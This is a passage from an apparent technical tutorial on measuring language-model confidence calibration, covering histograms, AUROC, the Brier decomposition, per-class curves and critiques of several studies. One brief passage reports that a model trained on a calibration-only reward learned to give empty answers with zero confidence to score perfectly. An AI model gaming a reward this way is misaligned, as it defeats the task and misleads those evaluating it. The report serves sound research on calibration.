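A single histogram can't show whether the model saved its high scores for its right answers. Splitting the earlier example of 1,000 answers does:

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers |
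|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 15 | 35 | 2% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 44 | 56 | 6% | 18% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 116 | 84 | 17% | 28% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 520 | 130 | 75% | 43% |

The wrong answers tend to have lower scores, so the scores carry some information, but 43 percent of the wrong answers are in the top bar. Discarding every answer scored below 0.8 would remove 175 wrong answers and 175 right ones. If the two columns of percentages were identical, the scores would not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

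In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) used a split of this kind on models that answer questions about images. They marked by hand whether responses to 1,000 problems described the image correctly, then compared the confidence that Qwen3-VL-4B stated in its correct and incorrect readings of the image. Before training with their calibration method, the confidence was high for both. After training, it was much lower for the incorrect readings and still fairly high for the correct ones.

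### A log-odds axis for scores near 1

Option probabilities are often so close to 1 that an ordinary histogram puts nearly all of them in one bar. Suppose a model typically gives its right answers a probability of 0.999 and its wrong answers 0.98. With bars of width 0.05, both groups fall in the last bar and the scores look collapsed. A histogram of log-odds separates the two groups, at about 6.9 and 3.9. Each extra nine adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, so 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 are almost evenly spaced.

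The scores in this example have not collapsed. They are badly scaled, and temperature scaling could spread them out.

Rounding can destroy the difference before anyone plots it. In bfloat16, a number format in common use for running language models, the largest value below 1 is 0.996, so a program that stores probabilities in it turns 0.999 into exactly 1, which has infinite log-odds. It is safer to compute the log-odds directly from the logits, at higher precision:

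$$\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = z_k - \log\sum_{j\neq k} e^{z_j}$$

A log-odds axis adds little for stated confidence, because models usually give whole percentages, often 100%. One bar for each stated value works better.

### Measures of spread and separation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary, but a few outliers can inflate it. If a model gives 900 answers a confidence of 1 and 100 answers a confidence of 0, the standard deviation is 0.30, even though 90 percent of the scores are identical. The percentage of scores at the most common value shows this concentration. For scores with many decimal places, the percentage in the bar with the most scores serves the same purpose, provided the report gives the bar's width.

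Neither measure uses the marks, so neither can show whether the variation is useful. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence scores on ConfidenceBench, for example, varied widely but were a poor guide to which answers were right. AUROC does use the marks, and in the table of 1,000 answers it is 0.68 if all the answers in a bar count as tied.

AUROC is noisy when there are few wrong answers. If the scores separate nothing and have few ties, its standard error is

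$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}}$$

If confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones, the standard error of the AUROC would be 0.063 with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so an AUROC of 0.60 would be weak evidence of separation. With 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, the standard error would be 0.020, and an AUROC of 0.60 would be strong evidence.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

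Some algebra shows how much calibration and separation each contribute to the Brier score. Take a group of answers that all have confidence $c_k$, and let $a_k$ be their accuracy. The right answers each have a squared error of $(1-c_k)^2$ and the wrong ones $c_k^2$, so the group's average is

$$a_k(1-c_k)^2 + (1-a_k)c_k^2 = (c_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$$

The first term on the right is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is the variance of the marks within the group, which remains even if the gap is zero. Let $w_k$ be the group's share of all answers. Averaged over the groups, the second term is

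$$\sum_k w_k a_k(1-a_k) = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) - \sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar{y})^2$$

because the variance of all the marks is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between them. Putting the pieces together gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration term}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{outcome variance}}$$

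The calibration term is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different scores, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Outcome variance depends only on the model's accuracy. It equals the Brier score of a model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence, which makes it a useful baseline.

Consider three models that are each right 70 percent of the time. The first always gives a confidence of 0.70. The second gives 0.95 to half its answers and 0.45 to the other half, and those halves are right 95 and 45 percent of the time. The third always gives 1.0.

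| | Always 0.70 | 0.95 or 0.45 | Always 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Outcome variance | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.1475 | 0.30 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Share at commonest value | 100% | 50% | 100% |

ECE doesn't distinguish the two models, although only the second model's confidence scores help identify wrong answers. Among 200 of its answers, 95 of the 100 high-confidence answers and 45 of the 100 low-confidence answers are right. That gives 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which form 140 × 60 = 8,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 95 × 55 = 5,225 pairs, and the scores tie in 2,950. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (5,225 + 1,475)/8,400, or about 0.80.

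For the second model, resolution equals the variance of the scores (0.25² = 0.0625). This holds for any perfectly calibrated model, because each group's accuracy equals its confidence. A wide histogram therefore indicates high resolution only if the model is calibrated.

The baseline, which is the outcome variance, also helps compare models with different accuracies. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied on ConfidenceBench at 0.103, but Gemini matched Claude's score mainly by getting more answers right. Claude's accuracy of 76 percent gives a baseline of 0.182, and its confidence scores improved on that by 0.079. Gemini's accuracy of 83 percent gives a baseline of 0.141, which its scores improved on by only 0.038.

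When bins mix different scores, the three parts no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Chance variation in accuracy between bins also inflates resolution. Even if the scores don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones at all, the expected resolution with $K$ bins and $n$ answers is about $(K-1)\,\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})/n$, where $\bar{y}$ is the overall accuracy. For 20 bins, 1,000 answers and an accuracy of 0.70, that is about 0.004.

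### Three kinds of collapse

| Where the scores gather | ECE | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | About 1 minus accuracy | Whether right answers score higher on a log-odds axis |
| At a few round numbers | Large or small | Accuracy at each number |
| Near the average accuracy | Close to 0 | AUROC and resolution |

A collapsed confidence range is easiest to notice when the scores cluster near 1, because the model is then visibly overconfident unless it is nearly always right, and easiest to miss when they cluster near the model's average accuracy.

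Confidence scores can be informative even if they take only a few round values. Suppose a model says 80 percent for half its answers and 90 percent for the rest. If it is right 70 percent of the time at both levels, its resolution is zero. If it is right 50 percent of the time at the lower level and 90 percent at the higher, its resolution is 0.04, and someone choosing which answers to check could learn a lot from whether the model said 80 or 90 percent.

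A narrow histogram may also be correct. If the model really has the same chance of being right on every question, identical scores are the best it can do, and AUROC will be 0.5. The scores and marks alone can't distinguish this uniform difficulty from a collapse, but extra evidence can:

- Compare accuracy between subjects or question types. If the model is right 90 percent of the time on geography and 50 percent on dates, with the same confidence on both, the scores have collapsed.
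- Add questions that are clearly easier or harder, or that nobody could answer, and see whether confidence changes.
- Compute another score for the same answers, such as a meaning probability. If it separates right answers from wrong ones, the questions weren't uniformly difficult for the model.

Xiao and colleagues made questions unanswerable by removing the images from DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems. Before training with their method, Qwen3-VL-4B's average confidence fell from 0.926 to 0.698 when the images were removed, so its scores could respond to a missing image. But with the images in place, its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.513). After training, AUROC was 0.797, and removing the images lowered average confidence from 0.834 to 0.218. The original model's poor separation is therefore unlikely to be due to the questions being equally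 hard, although the training also changed which questions the model got right.

### Crowding and collapse in 30 open models

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how common these patterns are. The researchers tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks and two tasks with free-form answers. On the classification tasks, they recorded the probability each model gave to each answer option and also asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10.

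The instruction-tuned models' option probabilities clustered near 1, more so in larger models. They averaged 0.875, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 for base models with slightly higher accuracy, and the tuned models' ECE was about twice as large (0.286 compared with 0.13 to 0.14). But their average spread was no smaller (0.119, compared with about 0.11 for the base models), so the confidence range evidently did not collapse completely in every tuned model. The paper calls these spreads variances, but they are probably standard deviations, because scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.875 can't have a variance above 0.109.

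In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, stated confidence collapsed because of the example scores in the prompt. The prompts for base models contained two solved examples, each with a confidence score. When both examples had the same score, the models' own scores varied less and correlated less with their option probabilities. A very high example score pushed the models' scores towards 8 to 10. Example scores that were close but different, such as 5 and 6, worked best. A researcher who finds a collapsed histogram of stated confidence should therefore check the examples in the prompt before attributing the collapse to the model.

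The tone of the prompt also shifted the histogram. Praising the model before asking the question raised average stated confidence across three base models from 8.4 to 8.8, while the average correlation between stated confidence and option probability fell from 0.27 to 0.13.

Across 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, stated confidence correlated more strongly with option probability when the stated scores were more widely spread, but the differences between the two were also larger. Zhang and colleagues conclude that spread can preserve the ranking of answers without making the scores calibrated. These regressions compare stated confidence with option probability rather than with whether the answers were correct, so they are indirect evidence about whether spread helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

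ECE can miss a loss of spread in stated confidence, as a comparison of two generations of Qwen shows. In the 14-billion-parameter base models, the standard deviation of stated confidence fell from 1.23 points in Qwen2.5 to 0.71 in Qwen3. Between the two generations, the average correlation between stated confidence and option probability fell from 0.34 to 0.22, but the ECE of stated confidence barely changed, from 0.144 to 0.151.

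In the study's one direct test of usefulness, GPT-4.1-nano answered each classification question 16 times, and the answer with the most votes won. Accuracy was 73.1 percent with equal votes, 75.3 percent when the model weighted its votes with one of three confidence phrases, and 78.3 percent when it used scores from 0 to 10. The finer scale probably helped, but the three conditions used different prompts, which may have changed the answers as well as the weights.

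### Training with and without a calibration reward

Reinforcement learning can cause a collapse near 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They rewarded one version only for correct answers. The other also stated a confidence $q$ and received

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

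where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call this method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The second term is the Brier penalty for a single answer.

If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$, which is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Resolution matters too, since a model that always states its average accuracy receives a larger Brier penalty than one whose scores separate answers more likely to be right from those less likely to be.

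The researchers removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the training questions and one of the two from another third, so the model's confidence should have been lower for some answers than for others.

In the HotpotQA histograms, the model trained with the correctness reward alone has nearly all its confidence scores between 0.9 and 1. The model trained with both rewards has many scores between 0.4 and 0.8 and some higher or lower, and its accuracy follows the diagonal closely. The table adds the baseline for each model's accuracy and two further comparisons.

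| Model and score | Accuracy | Outcome variance | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.233 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Both rewards (RLCR), stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.235 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Calibration reward added later, stated confidence | 62.0% | 0.236 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward, average probability of answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.233 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

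The first row is what a model with 63 percent accuracy would get by giving a confidence of 1.0 for every answer. In the last row, the same model's token probabilities have nearly the same ECE but the highest AUROC in the table. Most of them must also be close to 1, since they average about 0.99, but they still tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The first row's AUROC of 0.50 therefore can't be explained by the questions all being equally hard.

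The third row looks like a partial collapse near the average accuracy. For this row, Damani and colleagues started with the model trained only for correctness and applied the calibration reward only to the part of its output that discusses and states confidence. ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but the Brier score stayed at about the level a constant confidence would get, and AUROC was only 0.53.

Applying the calibration reward alone to the whole output gave a worse result, as the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00, the best possible, but its accuracy was also 0.00.

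Prompting explains little of the difference between the first two rows. RLCR models write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence. Giving the correctness-only model the same instruction lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

RLCR worked less well on other models. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, it cut ECE to 0.09, from 0.38 with the correctness reward alone. But AUROC was only 0.58, and the Brier score was 0.24, about the same as the outcome variance at 61.3 percent accuracy. Most of the improvement came from lowering the confidence scores rather than from separating right answers from wrong ones. With Qwen3-8B, AUROC was also 0.58 and ECE was still 0.23.

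Testing on new data can also hide a collapse. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the correctness-only model gave its usual confidence of 85 to 100 percent and happened to be right about 90 percent of the time, so it looked well calibrated. Damani and colleagues call this a spurious correlation. But averaged over six unfamiliar datasets, the model's ECE was 0.46 and its AUROC was 0.50.

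### Tracing inflated confidence inside a model

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that push its stated confidence up. They studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two sets of factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen, and on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Each model answered a question, then stated its confidence from 0 to 99 in a second step. Histograms split by correctness showed high confidence for both right and wrong answers.

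To track stated confidence inside the model, the researchers used the average logit for six high numbers (70 to 99) minus the average for six low ones (0 to 30), taken just before the model wrote its confidence. They then replaced the model's wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one and measured the change. Changes in this logit difference correlated with changes in stated confidence, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

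They focused on cases in which the model had been confidently wrong and its confidence fell sharply when the correct answer replaced its own. A control experiment on Qwen helps explain the drop. Replacing the model's answer with the correct one lowered the logit difference by 8.5, compared with 7.7 for a plausible wrong answer and 8.7 for an unrelated phrase of similar length. In these cases, confidence depended on whether the answer was the model's own and hardly at all on whether it was correct.

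To find the components responsible, Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the change. Testing every connection separately would have taken over 500,000 runs, so they used gradients to approximate the effects. To check the result, they removed the top 3,000 connections, less than 0.6 percent of the total, and the logit difference on PopQA and NQOpen shrank by 74 to 79 percent.

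The components that mattered most for stating confidence were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same for all three datasets. In Qwen, only about three of the top ten were also in the top ten for recalling the answer. This supports the view that stating confidence is partly separate from recalling facts, at least in a model of this size.

Finally, they edited the top ten components at the moment the model was about to state its confidence. Mean ablation replaces a component's activations with a fixed average taken from prompts with the corrected answers. Steering keeps the activations but subtracts a fixed direction from them, multiplied by a chosen strength. The direction is the average difference between activations with the model's own wrong answer and with the correct one. These are the results on all 14,267 PopQA questions, including those the models answered correctly:

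| Edit | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: Brier | Llama: ECE | Llama: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Mean ablation | 0.295 | 0.244 | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering, 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| Steering, 0.4 | 0.166 | 0.148 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering, 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, 0.7 | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.027 | 0.163 |
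| Steering, 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Editing ten components greatly reduces ECE, which is good evidence that the components affect stated confidence. It doesn't show that the edited scores are better at identifying wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, but the two columns for each model allow a partial check.

### Did the edited scores still separate right from wrong?

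Llama's ECE was lower after ablation (0.018) than after steering at 0.5 (0.063), but its Brier score was higher (0.161 against 0.146). Both edits happened after the model had answered, so accuracy and outcome variance were the same. The calibration term of the Brier score is at least the square of the ECE, and close to it when the gaps between confidence and accuracy are all of similar size. This gives about 0.000 after ablation and 0.004 after steering. By this estimate, steering had the better Brier score because its resolution was about 0.019 higher.

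Working out whether ablation left any separation requires Llama's accuracy, which can be estimated from the paper's temperature scaling results. Temperature scaling can lower an inflated score only as far as 0.5, so for a model this overconfident the best fit puts nearly every score there. The remaining ECE of 0.302 implies an accuracy of about 20 percent and an outcome variance of about 0.16. The Brier score after ablation was 0.161, so resolution was close to zero. Llama's confidence had probably collapsed to its average accuracy, with a score near 0.2 for almost every answer. After steering at 0.5, resolution was about 0.018.

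This second step is less certain than the comparison between the two edits. If Llama's accuracy were 25 percent, resolution after ablation would be about 0.027 instead of zero.

Zhao and colleagues report that both edits brought Llama's curve much closer to the diagonal on PopQA, but the published curves don't show whether the scores collapsed. A single cluster of answers with a confidence of 0.2 and 20 percent accuracy would also lie on the diagonal, and any other points could rest on very few answers. The paper's split histograms cover only the original scores. Redrawing them after each edit and reporting AUROC would show whether this happened.

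Strong steering seems to have collapsed Qwen's confidence to 0. Its original mean confidence of 0.661 and ECE of 0.492 imply an accuracy of about 17 percent. If a model with that accuracy always stated a confidence of 0, its ECE and Brier score would both equal its accuracy, and Qwen's were both 0.170 at a steering strength of 0.8. At a strength of 0.5, Qwen's Brier score was 0.130, which is better than the 0.141 outcome variance, the lowest Brier score any constant confidence could achieve.

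Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong steering may disrupt other useful computation, or that the average direction fits individual questions poorly. Both are compatible with a collapse. Ablation gives each edited component the same activations for every question, which removes any information those components carried about the particular answer. Steering preserves these differences at first, but a large enough shift pushes most scores to the bottom of the scale.

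The edits helped less on MMLU. Qwen was right 62.5 percent of the time there, so giving every answer a confidence of 62.5 percent would have a Brier score of 0.234. Its best Brier score with steering was worse, at 0.263. The paper also reports that steering cut the ECE of the larger Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068, but it gives no Brier score for that model, so part of the improvement could come from a collapsed confidence range.

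Platt scaling of the stated scores gave Llama an ECE of 0.008 on PopQA. It needed half the questions as marked training data, whereas the edits needed only a small set of wrong answers with their corrections. Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence as long as its fitted multiplier is positive, so it leaves AUROC unchanged.

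## Drawing and reading per-class calibration curves

The plots so far have mostly pooled all of a model's chosen answers. If a model is overconfident when it answers "yes" and underconfident when it answers "no", the two errors can cancel and make the model look perfectly calibrated in the pooled diagram. A per-class calibration curve covers a single class, which here means one answer from a fixed set, such as "yes", "harmful" or option B. It compares the probability the model gave that answer with how often the answer was correct.

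### Three levels of calibration

*Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three levels of calibration. Let $p_k$ be the probability the model gives to class $k$, $\mathbf{p}$ the full list of these probabilities, $\hat{k}$ the class the model chooses and $Y$ the true class.

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| Chosen answer | $P(Y=\hat{k} \mid p_{\hat{k}}=c)=c$ for every confidence $c$ |
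| Each class | $P(Y=k \mid p_k=q)=q$ for every class $k$ and probability $q$ |
| Whole vector | $P(Y=k \mid \mathbf{p}=\mathbf{q})=q_k$ for every class $k$ and list $\mathbf{q}$ |

Suppose a model gives options A to D the probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The first level of calibration concerns how often answers chosen with probability 0.6 are right. The second also covers how often B is true when B gets 0.3. The third applies to questions with exactly these four probabilities and requires all four to match the observed frequencies.

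A model that is calibrated at the third level is also calibrated at the other two, but not the reverse. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give a three-class example in which the model assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the classes in all six possible orders, equally often. When it predicts (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true frequencies are 0, 0.7 and 0.3. When it predicts (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Averaged over both cases, the second class is correct 60 percent of the time, which matches the predicted 0.6. The other errors average out too, so the model is calibrated on its chosen answers and on each class, but not on the whole vector.

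The first two levels are also different tests. A class with a probability above 0.5 is always the chosen one, so calibration on each class guarantees calibration on the chosen answer above 0.5, but not below it. For example, a class given 0.4 might be right 50 percent of the time when it is the model's first choice and 30 percent when it is the second. If both cases are equally common, the class curve passes through (0.4, 0.4), even though the model is underconfident in its chosen answers.

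With only two classes, one probability determines the other, so the second and third levels are the same. Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe all three levels as equivalent in that case, but a yes-or-no example below meets the first and fails the other two.

Calibration of the whole probability vector is hard to test. Even if a model rounded its four probabilities to tenths, there would be 286 possible vectors, so a test of 1,000 questions would average fewer than four questions per vector. Vaicenavicius and colleagues simplified the problem by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small images, into three groups. They then drew arrows on a triangle from the average prediction in each bin to the observed frequencies. For most tests of language models, per-class calibration is the strictest kind that is practical to check.

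### Drawing one class against the rest

1. Choose a class, such as "yes".
2. For every item in the test, record the probability the model gave that class, even if it chose another.
3. Mark the item 1 if the class is the true one and 0 if it isn't.
4. Draw the reliability diagram and histogram as before, with the share of 1s in each bin in place of accuracy.
5. Repeat the steps for the next class.

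A point below the diagonal means the model gave the class too much probability, and a point above means too little. "Overconfident" is a confusing word for these curves because a model that gives "yes" 0.2 when it should give 0.05 has put too much probability on "yes" but is underconfident in its answer, "no".

With two classes, a point at $(q, a)$ on the "yes" curve appears at $(1-q, 1-a)$ on the "no" curve, so plotting one curve is enough.

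A simpler alternative is to group the answers by the class the model chose and draw an ordinary reliability diagram for each group. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) uses this split to correct scores separately for each predicted class. The diagrams are easy to read because "overconfident" keeps its usual meaning, but with more than two classes they leave out the probabilities of the classes the model did not choose.

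### A class offset that pooling hides

Suppose a model answers "yes" to 100 questions and "no" to another 100, always with a confidence of 0.8. It is right on 65 of the "yes" answers and 95 of the "no" answers. Its pooled accuracy is 160 out of 200, or 80 percent, so the reliability diagram has a single point on the diagonal, and both the ECE and the signed gap are zero.

The "yes" curve has two points. When the model answered "yes", it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, and "yes" was correct 65 percent of the time. When it answered "no", it gave "yes" a probability of 0.2, and "yes" was correct 5 percent of the time. Both points, (0.8, 0.65) and (0.2, 0.05), are 0.15 below the diagonal. The model gives "yes" too much probability at both levels, which is a class offset.

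Temperature scaling can't remove this offset. Lowering 0.8 to 0.65 requires a temperature of about 2.2, but lowering 0.2 to 0.05 requires about 0.47. The usual fitting procedure would return exactly 1, because with two classes its loss depends only on the confidence in the chosen answer and whether that answer was right, and that confidence is already calibrated.

Platt scaling works if the researcher applies it to the probability of "yes" instead of the confidence in the chosen answer. Multiplying the log-odds of "yes" by 1.29 and subtracting 1.16 moves 0.8 to 0.65 and 0.2 to 0.05. The model's answers stay the same, but its confidence is now 0.65 for "yes" answers and 0.95 for "no" answers, and AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The original confidence range looked collapsed, but "yes" answers were more likely to be wrong than "no" answers.

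Kull and colleagues found the same kind of fault in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. After temperature scaling, a statistical test at the 1 percent level did not reject calibration on the chosen answers (p = 0.017). But class 2 was more common than predicted in every bin of its curve, and the model erred in the opposite direction on class 4. (The paper calls the error on class 2 an overestimate, but a predicted probability below the observed frequency is an underestimate.)

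Dirichlet calibration corrects a classifier's probabilities by taking their logarithms, multiplying them by a matrix of fitted weights, adding a constant for each class and applying the softmax. The constants can remove class offsets, and the weights can correct confusions between particular classes. In a classifier of house-number digits, one weight raised the probability of one digit whenever another digit had a high probability, and the classifier confused that pair 26 fewer times.

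The drawback is the number of parameters, which reaches 10,100 for 100 classes. Guo and colleagues had found that a similar method, matrix scaling, overfitted badly. Kull and colleagues added a penalty on the constants and on the weights that link different classes, and both methods then beat temperature scaling in many of their tests.

### Classwise ECE

Classwise ECE summarises the curves in one number. It calculates an ECE for each class and averages them:

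$$\text{classwise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{freq}_k(B_{m,k})-\text{prob}_k(B_{m,k})\bigr|$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $n$ is the number of items, and $B_{m,k}$ is the $m$-th bin when items are sorted by their predicted probability of class $k$. Within that bin, $\text{freq}_k$ is the share of items whose true class is $k$, and $\text{prob}_k$ is the mean predicted probability of $k$. In the yes-or-no example, every gap is 0.15, so the classwise ECE is 0.15, while the ordinary ECE is zero.

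*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) calls the same quantity static calibration error and also defines an adaptive version that uses equal-count bins. Software that reports static calibration error may calculate something else. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), a widely used implementation pools the classes before measuring the gaps. That would give zero instead of 0.15 on the yes-or-no example, so you can use the example as a quick test of any calibration software.

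Measuring calibration separately for each class can reverse the ranking of correction methods. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning on ImageNet, a set of images in 1,000 categories. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data.

| Correction | ECE | Class-conditional ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 0.224 |
| Histogram binning, classes pooled | 0.015 | 0.181 |
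| Histogram binning, each class separately | 0.083 | 0.156 |

Pooled binning greatly reduces ordinary ECE, while separate binning increases it. Both methods reduce class-conditional ECE, and separate binning reduces it more. With so many classes, each class's error is estimated from few images, so chance probably accounts for part of the larger figures.

Classwise ECE also shrinks as the number of classes grows. Suppose a model is overconfident in its chosen answers by $g$ and treats all classes alike. The other classes together then get too little probability, also by $g$, so the gaps add up to $2g$ and their average over the $K$ classes is about $2g/K$. With $g = 0.15$, the classwise ECE is 0.075 for four classes but only 0.003 for 100. A low value on a test with many classes therefore doesn't show that the model is well calibrated. A value well above $2g/K$ suggests that the errors differ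 between classes.

### The mistake of grouping by the true class

The most common mistake when checking calibration class by class is to group the items by their true class, which makes even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated.

Suppose a filter estimates the probability that a message is harmful. It assigns 0.2 to 900 messages and 0.8 to another 100, and both estimates are exactly right. It labels the first group benign and the second harmful, each with a confidence of 0.8. Since 180 messages in the first group and 80 in the second are harmful, the test set contains 260 harmful messages and 740 benign ones.

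| Grouping | Group | Messages | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the filter's answer | "Benign" | 900 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| By the filter's answer | "Harmful" | 100 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| By the true class | Benign | 740 | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| By the true class | Harmful | 260 | 0.8 | 0.31 |

The filter has no calibration error, but grouping messages by their true class makes it look badly overconfident on harmful messages and underconfident on benign ones. A fifth of the messages it gives a 0.2 probability of being harmful are harmful, and grouping by true class puts these expected misses together.

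Calibration concerns how often items with a given score belong to the class. Grouping items by their true class reverses this and measures how the model scores members of the class. For example, a one-against-the-rest curve drawn only from harmful messages would be a horizontal line at the top of the plot for any model, however well or badly calibrated, because the share of harmful messages would be 1 in every bin.

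Accuracy within each true class is still worth reporting because it shows what share of harmful messages the filter misses and what share of benign ones it flags by mistake. These are error rates, so there is no need to compare them with confidence.

Balancing the classes also makes the calibrated filter appear to underestimate harm. If a researcher discards benign messages at random until 260 remain, 42 percent of the messages scored 0.2 are now harmful, as are 92 percent of those scored 0.8. Discarding items at random from one class multiplies the odds of the other by a constant, here 740/260, which creates a class offset due entirely to the choice of test items. A researcher who knows how common harm is where the filter will be used can correct for this by weighting the classes to match.

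Some guarantees do apply within each true class. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, use conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. To decide whether to include a label, their method measures how unusual the item would be if it had that label, using distances between the model's activations. In the class-conditional version, it compares the result only with held-out examples of the same class:

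$$p(y) = \frac{\#\{\text{examples of class } y \text{ at least as unusual}\}+1}{\#\{\text{examples of class } y\}+1}$$

The set contains every label with $p(y)$ above a chosen error rate, such as 0.05. At that rate, the set includes the true label at least 95 percent of the time for each class if the new item and the held-out examples are interchangeable.

This is possible because the set can contain more than one label. If we applied the procedure to the filter's scores, it would return both labels for the 900 low-scored messages and "harmful" alone for the other 100. The sets would cover every harmful message and 97 percent of the benign ones, but for most messages they would not indicate which label is right.

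### The class figures in Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven public safety datasets, roughly half harmful and half benign. Each model chose either (A) to flag the content or (B) not to flag it. The confidence score was the renormalised option probability.

Hu reports an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones for Llama-3.1-8B, and describes the model as near-perfectly calibrated on harmful items. But the items are grouped by their true labels, so the figures have the problem just described and largely restate how often the model was wrong on each group.

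A rough calculation makes this clear. Llama's accuracy was 0.536 and its overall ECE 0.368, so if it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 0.904. It missed 7.7 percent of harmful items and flagged 84.8 percent of benign ones, which gives accuracies of 0.923 and 0.152. If its confidence had been 0.904 on every item, the gaps would have been 0.019 and 0.752. The same calculation comes close to the published figures for all five models in the main ranking:

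| Model | Harmful: calculated | Harmful: published | Benign: calculated | Benign: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.070 | 0.073 | 0.267 | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.251 | 0.250 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.044 | 0.085 | 0.345 | 0.322 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.346 | 0.310 | 0.097 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.752 | 0.730 |

Llama looks calibrated on harmful items because it flags nearly everything with a confidence of about 0.9, and so gets about 90 percent of the harmful items right. A model that flagged all items with a confidence of 1, regardless of their content, would have zero calibration error on the harmful group.

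Grouping items by the model's decision is more useful. On this balanced test, Hu's error rates imply that Llama was right on about 52 percent of the items it flagged and 66 percent of those it let through. For OLMo, the figures were 82 and 63 percent. Llama's flags would be much less reliable in ordinary use, where harmful content is rarer. If 5 percent of items were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, only about 5 percent of its flags would be right.

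A single temperature reduced overall ECE to between 0.035 and 0.051 for the other general-purpose models, but only to 0.118 for Llama, even with a fitted temperature of 9.0. A strong offset towards "flag" could explain this, since temperature scaling can't remove one. Plotting a curve for the probability of "flag" from the item-level scores that Hu released would help settle the question. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the same model trained to reason before answering, had much more balanced errors, with 16.5 percent false alarms and 20.8 percent misses.

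### Preference for particular option letters

An offset towards "flag" might be an offset towards the letter A. Hu tested this on four models and three of the datasets by swapping the letters, so that B meant "flag". The table shows six of the twelve results, each given as the false-alarm rate followed by the miss rate.

| Model and dataset | A means "flag" | B means "flag" |
|---|---|---|
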